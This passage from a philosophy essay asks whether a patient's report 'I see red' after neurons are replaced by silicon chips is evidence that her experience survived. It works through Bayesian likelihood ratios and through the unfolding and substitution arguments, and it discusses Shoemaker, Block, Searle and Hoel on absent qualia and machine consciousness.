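If sincerity requires only the right functional states, the surgeons guarantee it by preserving the patient's functional organization. A liar, unlike an honest speaker, is in functional states that would lead him to say something else if he thought it safe, and the operation does not put the patient in any such state. So once the doctor knows that her organization is intact, he learns nothing more from finding out that she is sincere.

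Sincerity in this functional sense could be useful to a doctor who didn't trust the surgeons. If a monitor showed that "I see red" came from the same steps of comparison and judgment as before, he could rule out both the outside computer that speaks for a trapped patient and Pelczar's spreadsheets. But this would be evidence only of how well the operation had gone. To conclude that her experience had survived, he would also have to assume that experience accompanies functional organization, which is the point in dispute.

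If sincerity requires the experience itself, a sincere "I see red" would prove that the patient has the experience, because she could not hold the belief without it. But no observer could tell that she was sincere in this sense. The doctor can check whether she hesitates, question her for hours, or record the activity of every chip, and he would get the same results if the experience were missing. He would have to know already that she had the experience to know that she held the belief.

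Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). He argues that if a functional isomorph has no experience, its reports may be mistaken introspection or, if introspection or meaningful speech requires consciousness, not introspection at all. He adds that even a proof that introspection is never wrong would not show that the isomorph has experience, because we would still have to ask whether it was introspecting.

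Chalmers remarks that the capacity for consciousness may be necessary for having any beliefs at all. If so, a patient with no experience would believe nothing, and any sincere report, whether "I see red" or "it is raining", would prove that she was conscious. The doctor would still be no better able to establish that the report was sincere. And if she had lost only her colour experience but could still hear and feel pain, she would have the capacity for consciousness and could sincerely but wrongly believe that she was seeing red. Her sincerity would therefore not show that she had the experience she was reporting.

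Unlike the doctor, the patient would not have to infer her experience from her words. Vacchablogga allows that her experience during the operation might count as evidence for her, though for no one else. But she could not keep this evidence afterwards, because her final judgments would be the same whatever she had experienced. Chalmers's account of direct phenomenal beliefs does not remove the problem, since he accepts that people can be wrong about whether one of their beliefs is of this kind.

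## How much the report changes the probability that experience survived

The doctor cannot tell whether the patient's report is sincere in the sense that requires experience, but he can still ask how much it raises the probability that she sees red. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

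Suppose before the operation the doctor puts a red card behind frosted glass and wonders whether the patient can see its colour. If she can, she will say "red" 95% of the time. If she can't, she will guess one of ten colours and say "red" 10% of the time. When she says "red", the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.1 = 9.5, so the doctor should multiply his odds that she can see the colour by 9.5. If he started at even odds, the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. A ratio of 1 would have left his odds unchanged.

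### When the doctor knows that the chips work

Let S be the claim that the substitutes play the same causal role as the neurons they replaced, E the claim that the patient's experience of red survived, and R her report "I see red" when the doctor holds up a red object. Assume that she would have said this without the operation. If S is true, she will also say it with chips, for reasons that do not mention experience. So

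P(R | S, E) = P(R | S, not-E) = 1.

The likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes's theorem gives

P(E | R, S) = P(R | S, E) × P(E | S) ÷ P(R | S) = P(E | S).

If the doctor knew that the chips worked and thought there was a 60% chance that her experience had survived, he should still think the chance is 60% after hearing her say "I see red."

The report leaves the probability that experience survived unchanged even if she wouldn't always say "I see red". Neurons are noisy, and she might have said it only 97% of the time without surgery. Working chips would give her the same tendency whether or not she had the experience, so the report would have a probability of 0.97 in both cases, and the ratio of the two probabilities would still be 1. Further answers wouldn't change the ratio either, since each would be as probable without the experience as with it.

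A sceptic who hears the patient say "I see red" and thinks she would have said it whether or not her experience survived has a reason to leave his opinion unchanged, but no reason to become more doubtful.

### When he does not know

A real doctor would be unsure whether the operation had worked. Suppose he thinks the chips have an even chance of playing the right causal role, so P(S) = 0.5. He thinks experience has a 60% chance of surviving if they do and a 10% chance if they don't: P(E | S) = 0.6 and P(E | not-S) = 0.1. Patients with working chips always say "I see red", while patients with faulty chips say it only 10% of the time, and for simplicity this 10% is the same whether or not they have the experience. Out of 1,000 such patients, he should expect these results:

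| Outcome | Patients | Say "I see red" |
|---|---|---|
| Chips work, experience survives | 300 | 300 |
| Chips work, experience is lost | 200 | 200 |
| Chips fail, experience survives | 50 | 5 |
| Chips fail, experience is lost | 450 | 45 |

Before the patient speaks, the probability that her experience survived is 350 out of 1,000, or 0.35. Of the 550 patients who say "I see red", 305 have the experience, so for this doctor her report is evidence of experience and raises the probability to about 0.55. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3.

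But it is evidence only because it shows that the operation probably worked. Among patients with working chips, 300 out of 500 have the experience, and all 500 speak. The probability rises because the report rules out 450 patients whose chips failed, few of whom have the experience. Under these assumptions, the size of the change is

P(E | R) − P(E) = [P(S | R) − P(S)] × [P(E | S) − P(E | not-S)].

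The first bracket is the rise in the doctor's probability that the chips work, from 0.5 to 0.91. The second is the difference between the probabilities he already gave to experience surviving if the chips work and if they don't, 0.6 − 0.1. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.20 in his probability that experience survived.

The report could never raise this doctor's probability that experience survived above 0.6. Even if patients with faulty chips never said "I see red", the report would make him certain that the chips worked, and his probability that experience survived would still be 0.6. Asking more questions could bring him closer to 0.6 but not past it.

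The same report would change the probability by different amounts for doctors with other views. A functionalist who is certain that experience survives whenever the chips work, and otherwise agrees with these numbers, would raise the probability that experience survived from 0.55 to 0.92. A doctor who thinks silicon is very unlikely to support experience, and sets both P(E | S) and P(E | not-S) at 0.05, would stay at 0.05. He applies the same theorem to the same figures for what patients say, and he agrees that the report is good evidence of working chips, but he doesn't think working chips make experience more likely.

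The doctor would learn more if the patient failed to say "I see red". A patient with working chips always says it, so if she said that everything had gone grey, he would know that the chips had failed, and the probability of experience would fall to 0.1. The more he trusts the surgeons, the less he learns from hearing "I see red". If he were already 99% sure that the chips worked, her report would raise the probability of experience only from 0.595 to just under 0.6.

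In real operations, speech and experience would probably fail together more often than they do in this example. A botched operation could leave the patient in a coma, without speech or experience, or it could only slow her down and perhaps leave both intact. Suppose that patients with faulty chips say "I see red" 90% of the time if they still have the experience and 1% of the time if they don't. The report would then bring the doctor's probability that her experience survived to about 0.63, slightly above the old limit. It would do so because "the chips failed" covers everything from a coma to a small delay, and the report helps him tell which occurred. If he already knew exactly what each chip was doing, the report would again leave his probability unchanged.

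### Whether the experiment would be worth performing

Chalmers sees no point in trying the silicon switch on himself, because we already know what he would report. Yet he thinks the result would be hard to dispute, and he expects that trying the switch would leave him "even more convinced" that functional organization determines qualia.

These remarks are hard to reconcile. If he would give the same report whether or not his experience changed, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the report should not make anyone more confident that experience survived. And if he already knows that the result will convince him further, he should be that convinced now.

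Vacchablogga uses the remark about there being no point to argue that empirical evidence cannot support Chalmers's main premise, which is that a rational, normally functioning being cannot be systematically wrong about its own experiences. A more modest rival principle covers only beings that have always been made of the same material as humans. On either principle, we should expect the same report after the switch, so the report can't be evidence for one over the other.

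Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt that anyone could build such a circuit. One could defend the experiment on the grounds that a successful demonstration should change the mind of anyone who doubts silicon mainly for this reason. But Chalmers can't have this in mind when he says that we know the result, because he already assumes that the circuit works.

Perhaps he is imagining himself as the subject, looking at a red apple on his desk, with more to go on than his own words. But suppose that flipping the switch did change his experience from red to blue. By his own account, he would notice nothing. He would presumably be just as convinced afterwards, so his conviction would not be a sign that his experience had stayed the same.

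The remarks fit together best when read with another principle he defends, that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in experience. Given this principle, a report that nothing changed is excellent evidence that nothing did. But anyone who accepts the principle can apply it to the imagined case and reach the same conclusion without surgery, so there is no point in operating. The result would be hard to dispute because the principle is hard to give up, especially when a colleague calmly insists that the apple stayed red. Many people would probably believe him, but they would be relying on trust they already had in such reports, and his report would not have tested that trust.

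The report would be some evidence that experience survived to someone who takes interactionist dualism seriously. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a one in five chance that experience affects neurons in some nonphysical way, so that a patient who lost it would say something else even if every chip worked. Of 1,000 patients with working chips, the 600 who keep their experience would all say "I see red", but only 320 of the 400 who lose it would. The report would then raise the probability of experience from 0.6 to about 0.65. Chalmers can ignore this possibility only because he is confident that the words would stay the same.

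### The unfolding argument

Scientists who study consciousness face the same difficulty, because they test their theories against what people report. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this difficulty to argue against integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed.

IIT identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Its measure, Φ (phi), is the amount of information lost when the system is divided in the way that loses the least. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) explains that the calculation considers only causes and effects inside the system, not its inputs and outputs. The theory therefore allows for unconscious systems that are perfect functional equivalents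 of human beings. A feedforward network, in which signals never loop back, has a Φ of zero, so according to IIT it has no experience, however well it talks.

For any recurrent network, meaning one with feedback loops, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to whatever accuracy one likes. Doerig and colleagues call the conversion "unfolding". The three-unit network described earlier is simple enough to unfold by hand. Its unit B has a loop, because it adds half its previous total to each new signal from A. We can remove the loop by sending A's signals down a line of relays, each holding a value for one step, and having a new unit add them up with smaller weights for older values:

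b(t+1) = a(t) + ½a(t−1) + ¼a(t−2) + ⅛a(t−3) + …

At step 5 the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5, the same as before, and the network outputs "red" on time. But one unit has become a chain as long as the period over which it has to retain inputs. An unfolded brain would likewise need far more neurons than a skull can hold, and Doerig and colleagues suggest this is why brains have loops.

Doerig and colleagues then imagine surgery much like the patient's. Surgeons replace the areas of the brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that receives the same nerve impulses and sends the same ones on. The rest of the brain works as before. The imagined patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears, and every hearing test gives the same result as before. If defenders of IIT accept that she still hears consciously, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment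 supports them, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is then outside science. They argue that brain scans cannot settle the matter, because we can't treat any brain activity as a sign of consciousness before we know how the two are related.

IIT also implies that a system can misreport what it experiences. Suppose a feedforward network reports seeing a picture of a cat. An engineer inserts a recurrent module with exactly the structure that IIT associates with the smell of ham, then adds another feedforward network that reverses the module's effect on the signals. The whole system still reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

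Unfolding preserves much less than neural replacement, because it keeps the inputs and outputs but changes the organization between them. IIT also differs from the biological view because it allows for consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract network structure, as *When philosophical nuance matters* points out. A defender of IIT could therefore think that a patient with one chip for every neuron still sees red, while a patient with an unfolded brain sees nothing. Both patients would say "I see red", so the doctor could not use their reports to decide whether the defender was right.

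A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a theory as probable as it was, so it doesn't show that the theory is false or unscientific. Doerig and colleagues say that their argument favours functionalist theories, on which the patient with the implant still hears. But her remark about the rain is as probable on IIT as on functionalism, so it can't favour functionalism. Any advantage would have to come from something else, such as the greater simplicity of a theory that treats identical reports alike.

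### The substitution argument

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue that the problem affects nearly every current theory. They begin with a model of how scientists test a theory. An experiment produces report data, such as what the subject says or which button she presses, and internal data, such as a brain scan. The experimenter infers the subject's experience from the report data, while the theory predicts it from the internal data, or at least narrows it down to a set of possible experiences. If the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, either the theory or the inference is wrong. Kleiner and Hoel call this a falsification and write it as inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*), where *o* is the whole set of data.

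Kleiner and Hoel call internal data and report data independent if the internal data can vary while the report data stay the same. Suppose they are independent and the theory makes at least two predictions that have no experience in common. Then for any report, there could be two systems that both produce it but differ internally, so that the theory makes these incompatible predictions about them. The experimenter infers the same experience for both because their reports are the same, so the theory must disagree with the inference in at least one case. Since this holds for every possible report, either all the experimenter's inferences are wrong or the theory is already false.

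A biological theory might predict that the patient experiences red with her original neurons but experiences nothing once chips replace them. She says "I see red" in both cases, and the experimenter infers that she experiences red in both. This would seem to refute the theory, even though nobody has performed the operation.

That is too easy, because Kleiner and Hoel's experimenter infers experience from the report data alone and so must draw the same conclusion about everyone who says the same words. A doctor who follows the probability calculation uses everything he knows. He can consistently think that experience is very likely in a person with neurons who says "I see red" and much less likely in a person with chips who says it.

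Kleiner and Hoel consider a similar objection, that scientists should trust only human reports. They reply that the behaviour of other creatures would then carry no information about consciousness. If an animal acted as though it were in pain and a theory predicted that it felt none, we would have to side with the theory. That would be a bad rule, but the doctor does not need it. An animal's behaviour can be evidence of pain as long as we think the animal is more likely to behave that way if it is in pain than if it isn't. The patient's report is different because the doctor knows that working chips would produce it whether or not experience survived.

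Their stronger reply is that the internal data can vary within human brains, for example when researchers stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses and the subject's reports stay the same. If a theory predicts that experience changes in such a case, the researchers can't confirm it from the reports, even though none of the subject's neurons have been replaced.

Kleiner and Hoel show that a theory cannot be falsified if a subject's reports completely determine what it predicts about the subject's experience. The predictions can then never conflict with the reports, and anyone could work this out from the design of the experiment without running it. Behaviourism is the obvious example. They think the same is arguably true of global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain.

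A physicist can predict the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules and then check the prediction with a thermometer. Researchers have no such instrument for consciousness, because the subject's physical state determines both the brain scan and the report. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2021) objects that a thermometer's reading also depends on the physical state of the gas. That is true, but the reading would change if the temperature were different, whereas the patient would still say "I see red" if her experience had gone, so her report cannot be used to check whether it survived.

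Kleiner and Hoel see two ways to avoid this problem. Someone might find a theory or method of inference in which the two kinds of data are only partly dependent, though Kleiner and Hoel know of none. Or physics might not be causally closed, in which case experience would itself affect what the body does. This second possibility also gave a reason to run Chalmers's experiment.

### Whether functionalism escapes

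Ganesh replies on behalf of functionalists that a change in the internal data need not change the prediction. If surgeons replace neurons with chips, a scan will show silicon instead of cells, but a functionalist theory predicts an experience of red before and after the replacement. The report agrees with the prediction both times, so the replacement does not falsify the theory. Ganesh objects that Kleiner and Hoel define independence so broadly that it includes falsification from the start.

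He then offers a proof that no substitution can falsify what he calls a Level-1 functionalist theory. On such a theory, experience depends only on a system's functional states, which are defined by how they lead to other states and to outputs. He borrows an example from Jake Hanson and Sara Walker, a tollbooth whose counter cycles through eight states. One version of its circuit uses feedback and the other does not, so the same functional state appears as the digits 100 in one and 111 in the other. A Level-1 theory must make the same prediction for both, because it treats the physical encoding of states as irrelevant.

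This proof does not cover functional organization in Chalmers's sense, which includes the states of the separate components. The two tollbooth circuits differ at that level, which Ganesh calls Level 2. More simply, the substitution argument does not apply to organizational invariance because that principle covers only functional isomorphs. An unfolded brain is not a functional isomorph of the original, so its report "I see red" can't conflict with the principle.

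A Level-1 theory avoids falsification, but it has an implication that is hard to accept. By Ganesh's definition, any two systems that give the same outputs for all possible inputs have the same functional structure. Pelczar's spreadsheets seem to meet this condition, so if the patient was conscious before surgery, a body run by spreadsheets would be conscious too.

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) replies that a functionalist objection of this kind ties consciousness to inputs and outputs alone, which makes the theory trivial because nothing the patient said could ever count against it. Ganesh's paper offers a possible defence. He notes that many functional states share the same output, so we can't infer the state from the output. For example, the three-unit network is silent at both step 0 and step 4, though its units are in different states, and one step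 later it outputs "red" in only one of the two cases. Ganesh is right that a single report doesn't settle the state, but Hoel is right that the complete set of possible reports does, because if we knew how the network would respond to every possible series of inputs, we would know everything about its Level-1 state.

Hoel also extends the substitution argument to programs. Different programs can compute the same function, as when two sorting methods produce the same list, and every computable function has a shortest program. Suppose we replace a system's program with the shortest equivalent. If a theory's prediction about consciousness changes, it mismatches the reports, which have stayed the same. If the theory makes the same prediction for every equivalent program, its predictions depend only on the function, and the theory is trivial.

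From this he argues that current language models are not conscious. A lookup table could in principle give all the same answers as a language model, and he thinks that no testable, non-trivial theory could count a lookup table as conscious. The argument may not apply to humans, because they keep learning and a fixed table does not. This does not help the doctor, since chips that play the full causal role of neurons would keep learning too.

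Hoel's argument also depends on assuming that trivial theories are false. He acknowledges that without this assumption he could conclude only that no informative scientific theory would count the models as conscious. In the patient's case, the likelihood calculation could support only that weaker conclusion. Her reports can't test the claim that experience depends only on function, but the claim could still be true.

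### Whether every report deserves the same trust

Defenders of IIT reject the assumption that identical reports always deserve identical treatment. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), one of the main objections to the unfolding argument is that healthy adults can check reports against their own first-person experience, while the substituted system's reports have no equivalent check. A blog post, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), describes a related published defence of IIT, whose supporters say that when we compare a human with a black box that behaves the same way, we may count what we know about the human's internal structure in the human's favour.

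Probability theory allows a person to assign a high probability to experience given the report and a human brain, and a low one given the same report and an unfolded brain. But the reports can't justify the difference, because they are the same in both cases. Both defenders of IIT, who accept the difference, and functionalists, who deny it, need some other reason for their view.

*When philosophical nuance matters* argues that Doerig and colleagues describe function too coarsely. If a system's function includes the structure of its network, unfolding changes the function, and IIT starts to look like a kind of functionalism. The disagreement is then over how much of the brain's organization matters. On this view, a patient keeps her function if a chip replaces each neuron, but not if her brain is unfolded.

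Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT undermines the first-person evidence its defenders appeal to. If the theory is true, they argue, neither the level nor the content of consciousness affects what people report, so we can't trust even reports of first-person experience. Yet IIT starts from axioms about experience that rest on such reports, so accepting the theory would mean giving up the reasons for accepting it. The dispute has continued, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites the unfolding argument along with replies to it and a defence.

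This objection resembles Shoemaker's argument about beings that have no experience but share our beliefs about it. It is a problem for anyone who thinks experience could disappear while the words stayed the same, including defenders of the biological view. They could answer that in an ordinary brain the same neurons produce both the experience and the report, so the two reliably occur together even if the experience has no effect on the words. Chips might produce only the report. But this answer assumes that people with ordinary brains have the experiences they report, and we need a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on the reports.

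## Why ordinary reports are trusted, and whether the reason carries over

Before the operation, the patient's neurons determined her words as completely as the chips did afterwards. A physiologist could have followed the signals from her retina to her mouth and explained why she said "I see red" without mentioning experience. So if her report after surgery is no evidence of experience because the chips would have produced it anyway, her report before surgery seems to have been no evidence either, and the same goes for everyone else's.

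A critic can give a simple answer to part of this challenge. The patient's reports before and after surgery are both evidence of which state her brain is in, but not that experience accompanies that state. When she named the colour of the card behind the frosted glass before surgery, the doctor could tell from her answer which of several states her brain was in. He already assumed that people with brains in that state experience red. After surgery, he can still tell from her answer which state her brain is in, but it is now a state of chips, and he may not be willing to assume that experience goes with it.

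Given this answer, the critic must justify the assumption about neurons. Shoemaker's argument is meant to show that the critic cannot do so. Chalmers responded to that argument by denying that a being without experience could share our beliefs about experience.

### Shoemaker's argument

In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Shoemaker (1975) defends functionalism against Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who had suggested that two states might play the same functional role even though only one of them had any felt quality. His main example is pain, which makes people wince, complain, and believe that they have been cut or burnt. Pain also makes people believe that they feel a certain way. Shoemaker calls this a qualitative belief. Any state with the same functional role as pain would have all these effects, including the qualitative belief.

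Suppose a man is in such a state but feels nothing. He behaves as if he is in pain, and when he introspects he concludes that he is. Shoemaker cannot see what would count as evidence that the man is wrong. A brain scan might show that he lacks some physical state that other people are in whenever they think they are in pain. But those people have only behaviour and introspection as evidence that what they have is real pain, and if that is enough for them, it is enough for him, since he has the same evidence.

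Shoemaker concludes that if absent qualia were possible, nobody could know by introspection that they had any experiences. Since people obviously do know how they feel, he holds that absent qualia are logically impossible. He relies on a causal theory of knowledge, on which nobody can know about a feature of a mental state if its presence or absence makes no difference to what the state causes. He denies relying on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim nobody could check is meaningless.

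Even if the argument succeeds and the patient is having some colour experience when she says "I see red", her report does not show which one. Shoemaker rules out only the complete absence of felt quality. He accepts that two people with the same functional organization might have systematically different colour experiences, like Chalmers's Mary and Inverted Mary.

In a later paper, *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, Shoemaker calls the felt character of a state "self-intimating", meaning that such a state by its nature makes the subject aware of that character, at least if she reflects. This would guarantee that a patient who has an experience can become aware of it. The doctor needs the converse, that a patient who believes she has an experience does have one.

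### Block's answer

In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) accepts that people know what their pains feel like, and he does not object to a causal theory of knowledge. But he denies that the possibility of absent qualia implies that qualia make no difference to what pain causes.

He compares the brain to a hydraulic computer, which works by moving fluid through pipes. An electrical computer could have the same functional organization without any fluid, but the hydraulic one would still stop if its fluid were removed. In the same way, the felt quality of human pain could be essential to producing human beliefs and complaints about pain, even if something else produced them in a being that felt nothing.

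According to Block, Shoemaker takes his opponents to think of qualia as like the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer. The colour doesn't affect how the computer works, so nobody outside can know what it is. But someone who believes absent qualia are possible can instead think of qualia as like the fluid.

Block traces the mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that the felt quality of pain is independent of what pain causes. The claim could mean that pain itself might lose its felt quality and still have the same effects. If that is true, a causal theory of knowledge does make the quality unknowable, but the possibility of absent qualia gives no reason to think it is true of human pain. Or the claim could mean only that some other state might have the same effects as pain without the felt quality. That follows trivially if absent qualia are possible, but it doesn't prevent anyone from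 knowing about real pain.

His own example of such a state involves a hollow head. Inside it, a little man watches a panel of lights connected to the sense organs and keeps a number on a blackboard to record the system's current state. He looks up the number and the pattern of lights in an enormous table, presses the buttons it specifies, and chalks up the next number. The body behaves exactly as the person described by the table would. When it calls for aspirin, the little man need not have a headache, and Block sees no obvious reason to think that the whole system has one. Block uses the example to show that, even if this system feels nothing, nobody should infer that real headaches have no effects. He says it is not supposed to convince anyone that absent qualia are possible.

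Neural replacement is like converting a hydraulic computer to electricity one pipe at a time. Suppose the computer prints "Fluid pressure normal" when the pressure in a certain pipe is within limits. Engineers replace that pipe with a wire, and later all the others, adding converters wherever a pipe still meets a wire. A voltage now makes the machine print the message at exactly the same times as before. The message is now false, but it was good evidence about the fluid before the conversion, even though the machine still prints it afterwards.

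This seems a good reply to Shoemaker's argument as stated, because it shows that people with ordinary brains could know their own experiences even if a functional isomorph had none. It does not completely answer his question about the brain scan. An engineer can open the computer and look for fluid, but a person who wonders whether experience causes her beliefs about it can only introspect again, and she would reach the same conclusion whatever the cause. So on Block's account she can know that she is in pain, but she can't prove it to someone who suspects that she is the electrical kind of machine.

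Shoemaker also argues that when a person says he feels a sharp pain, this is good evidence of some felt state, because such a state normally causes people to say so. He thinks denying this would lead to an intolerable scepticism about other people's pains. Block can agree, since the hydraulic computer's message was normally caused by fluid too. But what normally causes the report in people with neurons may not normally cause it in people with chips. Shoemaker continues to defend his conclusion in a direct response, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. He and Block agree that functionalism would fail as a general theory of mind if a state with no felt quality could be functionally equivalent to pain.

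### What causes the report on each view

The exchange shows that the report could be good evidence of experience before surgery but poor evidence after it, depending on what causes it in each case. The table compares six views on the assumption that each chip has the same causal role as the neuron it replaced.

| View | Cause of the report before surgery | Cause after surgery | Worth of the report after surgery |
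|---|---|---|---|
| Experience is a functional state | The functional state that is the experience | The same functional state, in chips | Evidence of experience, because it is evidence of the functional state |
| Experience is a neural state | The neural state that is the experience | A chip state, which is not that neural state | No evidence; the experience has gone |
| Experience depends on physical processes by law | A neural process that experience accompanies | A chip process that experience may accompany | As good as the case for a law that covers chips |
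| Experience has no effects | Neurons, which separately cause the experience | Chips, which may or may not cause an experience | Indirect at best |
| Experience acts on the brain | Neurons and experience together | Chips, and experience if it survives | A real test, unless the chips copy the effect of experience |
| Illusionism | Processes that produce a judgment about qualia | Chip processes that produce the same judgment | Evidence of the judgment; there are no qualia to detect |

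The first two views are the ones Block (2001) contrasts in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while physicalists, in his sense, identify it with whatever fills that role in the brain. Both hold that experience causes an ordinary person's report, but they disagree about whether the patient's chips have preserved that cause or replaced it with another. A physicalist could still think that experience survives if they identify it with a property that neurons and chips could share, such as a rhythm of activity.

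Chalmers's organizational invariance belongs in the third row, and so would a law that tied experience to living cells. Ordinary reports would be equally trustworthy under either law, but only Chalmers's would let the doctor conclude that the patient with chips still sees red.

Someone who thinks experience has no effects can still hold that it regularly accompanies the report. In some electric kettles, the same current heats the water and lights a small lamp. A person in the next room who hears the water boil can infer that the lamp is on, although the lamp does nothing to boil the water. He can no longer infer this if someone has swapped the kettle for a model that may have no lamp. But he knows about kettle lamps because he has seen one lit, and he could not have seen it if it had no effect on anything. Shoemaker's argument therefore damages this view much more than it damages Block's.

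If experience acts on the brain, removing it could change what the patient says. Suppose that in the three-unit network, experience adds ½ to unit B at each step while the subject looks at a pinkish object with a cone difference of 3. B then rises from 0 to 3.5, 5.25 and 6.125, which is enough for the network to output "red". Without the extra ½, it outputs nothing, as in the earlier example. If the surgeons built the chip from the physical rule alone, the missing report would show that the experience had gone. But if they designed it by measuring what B did in a conscious subject, they would include the extra ½, and the chip would keep adding it even without the experience. The report is therefore a test for experience only if the surgeons leave the effect of experience out of their design.

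### Grounds for trusting other people

Nobody can observe another person's experience, so the doctor must have some other reason to trust ordinary reports. If that reason is behaviour alone, it also applies to the patient, because she behaves as she would have without surgery. But it applies to Pelczar's spreadsheets too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives other examples from Searle's work. Toy robotic dogs, computers and even radios behave in some ways like conscious people, and few would take this alone as proof that they are conscious.

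Searle adds the condition that behaviour must have causes relevantly like those of our own behaviour. He is sure that his dog is conscious partly because of how it behaves, and partly because he can see that it has eyes, ears and skin and that its behaviour has such causes. By this standard, the doctor can trust other people and many animals, since their nervous systems resemble his, but he can't automatically trust a patient with a silicon brain. The patient still has human eyes, ears and skin, but the surgeons have replaced the brain, which Searle thinks matters most.

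How much this excludes depends on which resemblances are relevant. The patient's chips resemble neurons in the signals they exchange but not in their chemistry. Searle thinks the resemblance must extend to the brain's power to cause consciousness, but he gives no test for that power. *Commentary/Searle*, a response to his 1980 paper on minds and programs, asks how he could know he had built a silicon mind without an abstract description of what it shared with a carbon one. A functionalist would say that the two share functional organization. Searle would disagree, but he would still need a different description to apply his criterion to the patient.

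Brian McLaughlin similarly thinks that people treat similar behaviour mainly as a sign of similar physical make-up, in a response that Block (2002) discusses in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*. People readily accept that a human baby is conscious, though it functions very differently from an adult, but would have little reason to think the same of a robot baby that behaved just like it. They also accept that a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease has sensations. If McLaughlin is right, learning about the patient's chips should remove most of the doctor's reason for trusting her report.

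Block agrees that physical resemblance is a substantial part of the justification, but not that it is the whole justification. He describes the justification as an inference from similar effects to similar causes. If two beings behave alike but their behavior has different physical causes, the common cause might still be consciousness, realized in two different materials.

Trusting ordinary reports is a form of inference to the best explanation. The doctor talks about how colours look because he experiences them, and the simplest explanation of why other people talk the same way is that they experience colours too. Block cites Elliott Sober, who treats our belief in other minds as reasoning to a common cause. Block points out that evidence of unrelated ancestry or different mechanisms weakens such reasoning.

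The patient has human ancestry, but the operation itself explains why she still talks like other people. It doesn't explain why her original brain produced such words, and experience may be part of that explanation. Her report might then be evidence that experience once helped produce such words, but not that it still does. Similarly, a perfectly forged letter is evidence that someone once wrote in that hand, since the forger must have learned from genuine letters, but not that the same person wrote this letter.

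Another of Block's examples shows how hard it is to do without reports altogether. Stephen White had asked how we know that creatures with brains like ours but different DNA are conscious. Block imagines a virus that replaces the DNA in an adult's cells, and suggests that we might find no noticeable effect on consciousness. But if the brain kept working as before, people would report no change whether or not their DNA mattered to experience, so their reports would be no better as a test of DNA than the patient's are as a test of silicon. Block also suggests a better test. If scientists understood why a certain brain activity is the basis of consciousness, they could check that it continued after the DNA had changed. They could do the same for the patient, but they would first need to know whether the activity has to take place in neurons.

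### Commander Data

Block uses Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, to find out what remains when physical resemblance is removed. He stipulates that Data matches humans in every causal relation that common sense recognizes among mental states, inputs and outputs. For example, injury puts Data in a state that makes him moan. But the physical basis of his states has nothing in common with the physical basis of human ones, except what both share with mindless things such as toasters. Data's brain might be made of etched silicon chips.

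Block argues that Data's ordinary functioning is a reason to think he is conscious, but that further discoveries can cancel this reason. Suppose all of an android's states that function like pain turned out to be of a kind that, in humans, only regulates the pituitary gland and never involves experience. The android would still function just as we do, but the discovery would weaken the case that it is conscious. Block then stipulates that Data's brain differs from ours but has no such telling features.

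Block thinks the difference doesn't show that Data has no experience. He distinguishes a mere reason for believing something from a "ground of rational belief", which is strong enough for knowledge. Data's silicon may be a reason to doubt that he is conscious, but it isn't a ground for believing that he is not. People who met Data would reasonably be sure that he was conscious, but they would lose their ground for that belief on learning that he wasn't human. Block concludes that we have no ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and no conception of what such a ground would be.

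This is a problem for Searle too, who says that whether a given machine has the brain's causal powers is an empirical question. Block replies that nobody now has any idea how to test this. In conversation, Searle suggested that the question is empirical because if he were the device, he would know from his own point of view whether he was conscious. Block answers that this would not make the claim testable in any ordinary sense. In the replacement case, the patient is the device and may know whether she is conscious, but she would say "I see red" either way.

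Block considers some possible tests of whether Data is conscious. If surgeons connected Block's brain to Data's and Block seemed to see through Data's eyes, that might be some evidence that Data was conscious, but perhaps Block's own brain would be supplying whatever Data's lacked. Another test would use psychological laws, such as the law that people's judgments of brightness rise in proportion to the energy of the light raised to a certain power. Data might not obey this law, and then nobody would know whether it was a law of consciousness or only of human brains. The patient would obey it because the surgeons have preserved the causes of her judgments, so we could not learn from this test whether she still has experiences.

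The patient is much more like us than Data is. She matches her former self neuron by neuron, whereas Data matches humans only at the level of common-sense psychology and so is not a functional isomorph in Chalmers's sense. Block's example of a possible basis for human consciousness is a kind of oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus. The patient's chips preserve the rhythm of the signals, so if only the rhythm matters, the doctor could have a physical reason to think that she sees red. But the chemistry behind the signals might matter too, and the chips may not preserve it. Data's case therefore shows that her behaviour could not settle whether she has experience without some account of which physical features matter. It doesn't show that her experience is equally beyond our knowledge.

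Block accepts that Data can think and doubts only whether Data has experiences. Pautz and Stoljar explain in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Block's work that he is a functionalist about belief and desire and a computationalist about intelligence. On this view, Data has beliefs and desires because he has the right functional properties. By the same standard, the patient would sincerely believe that she sees red.

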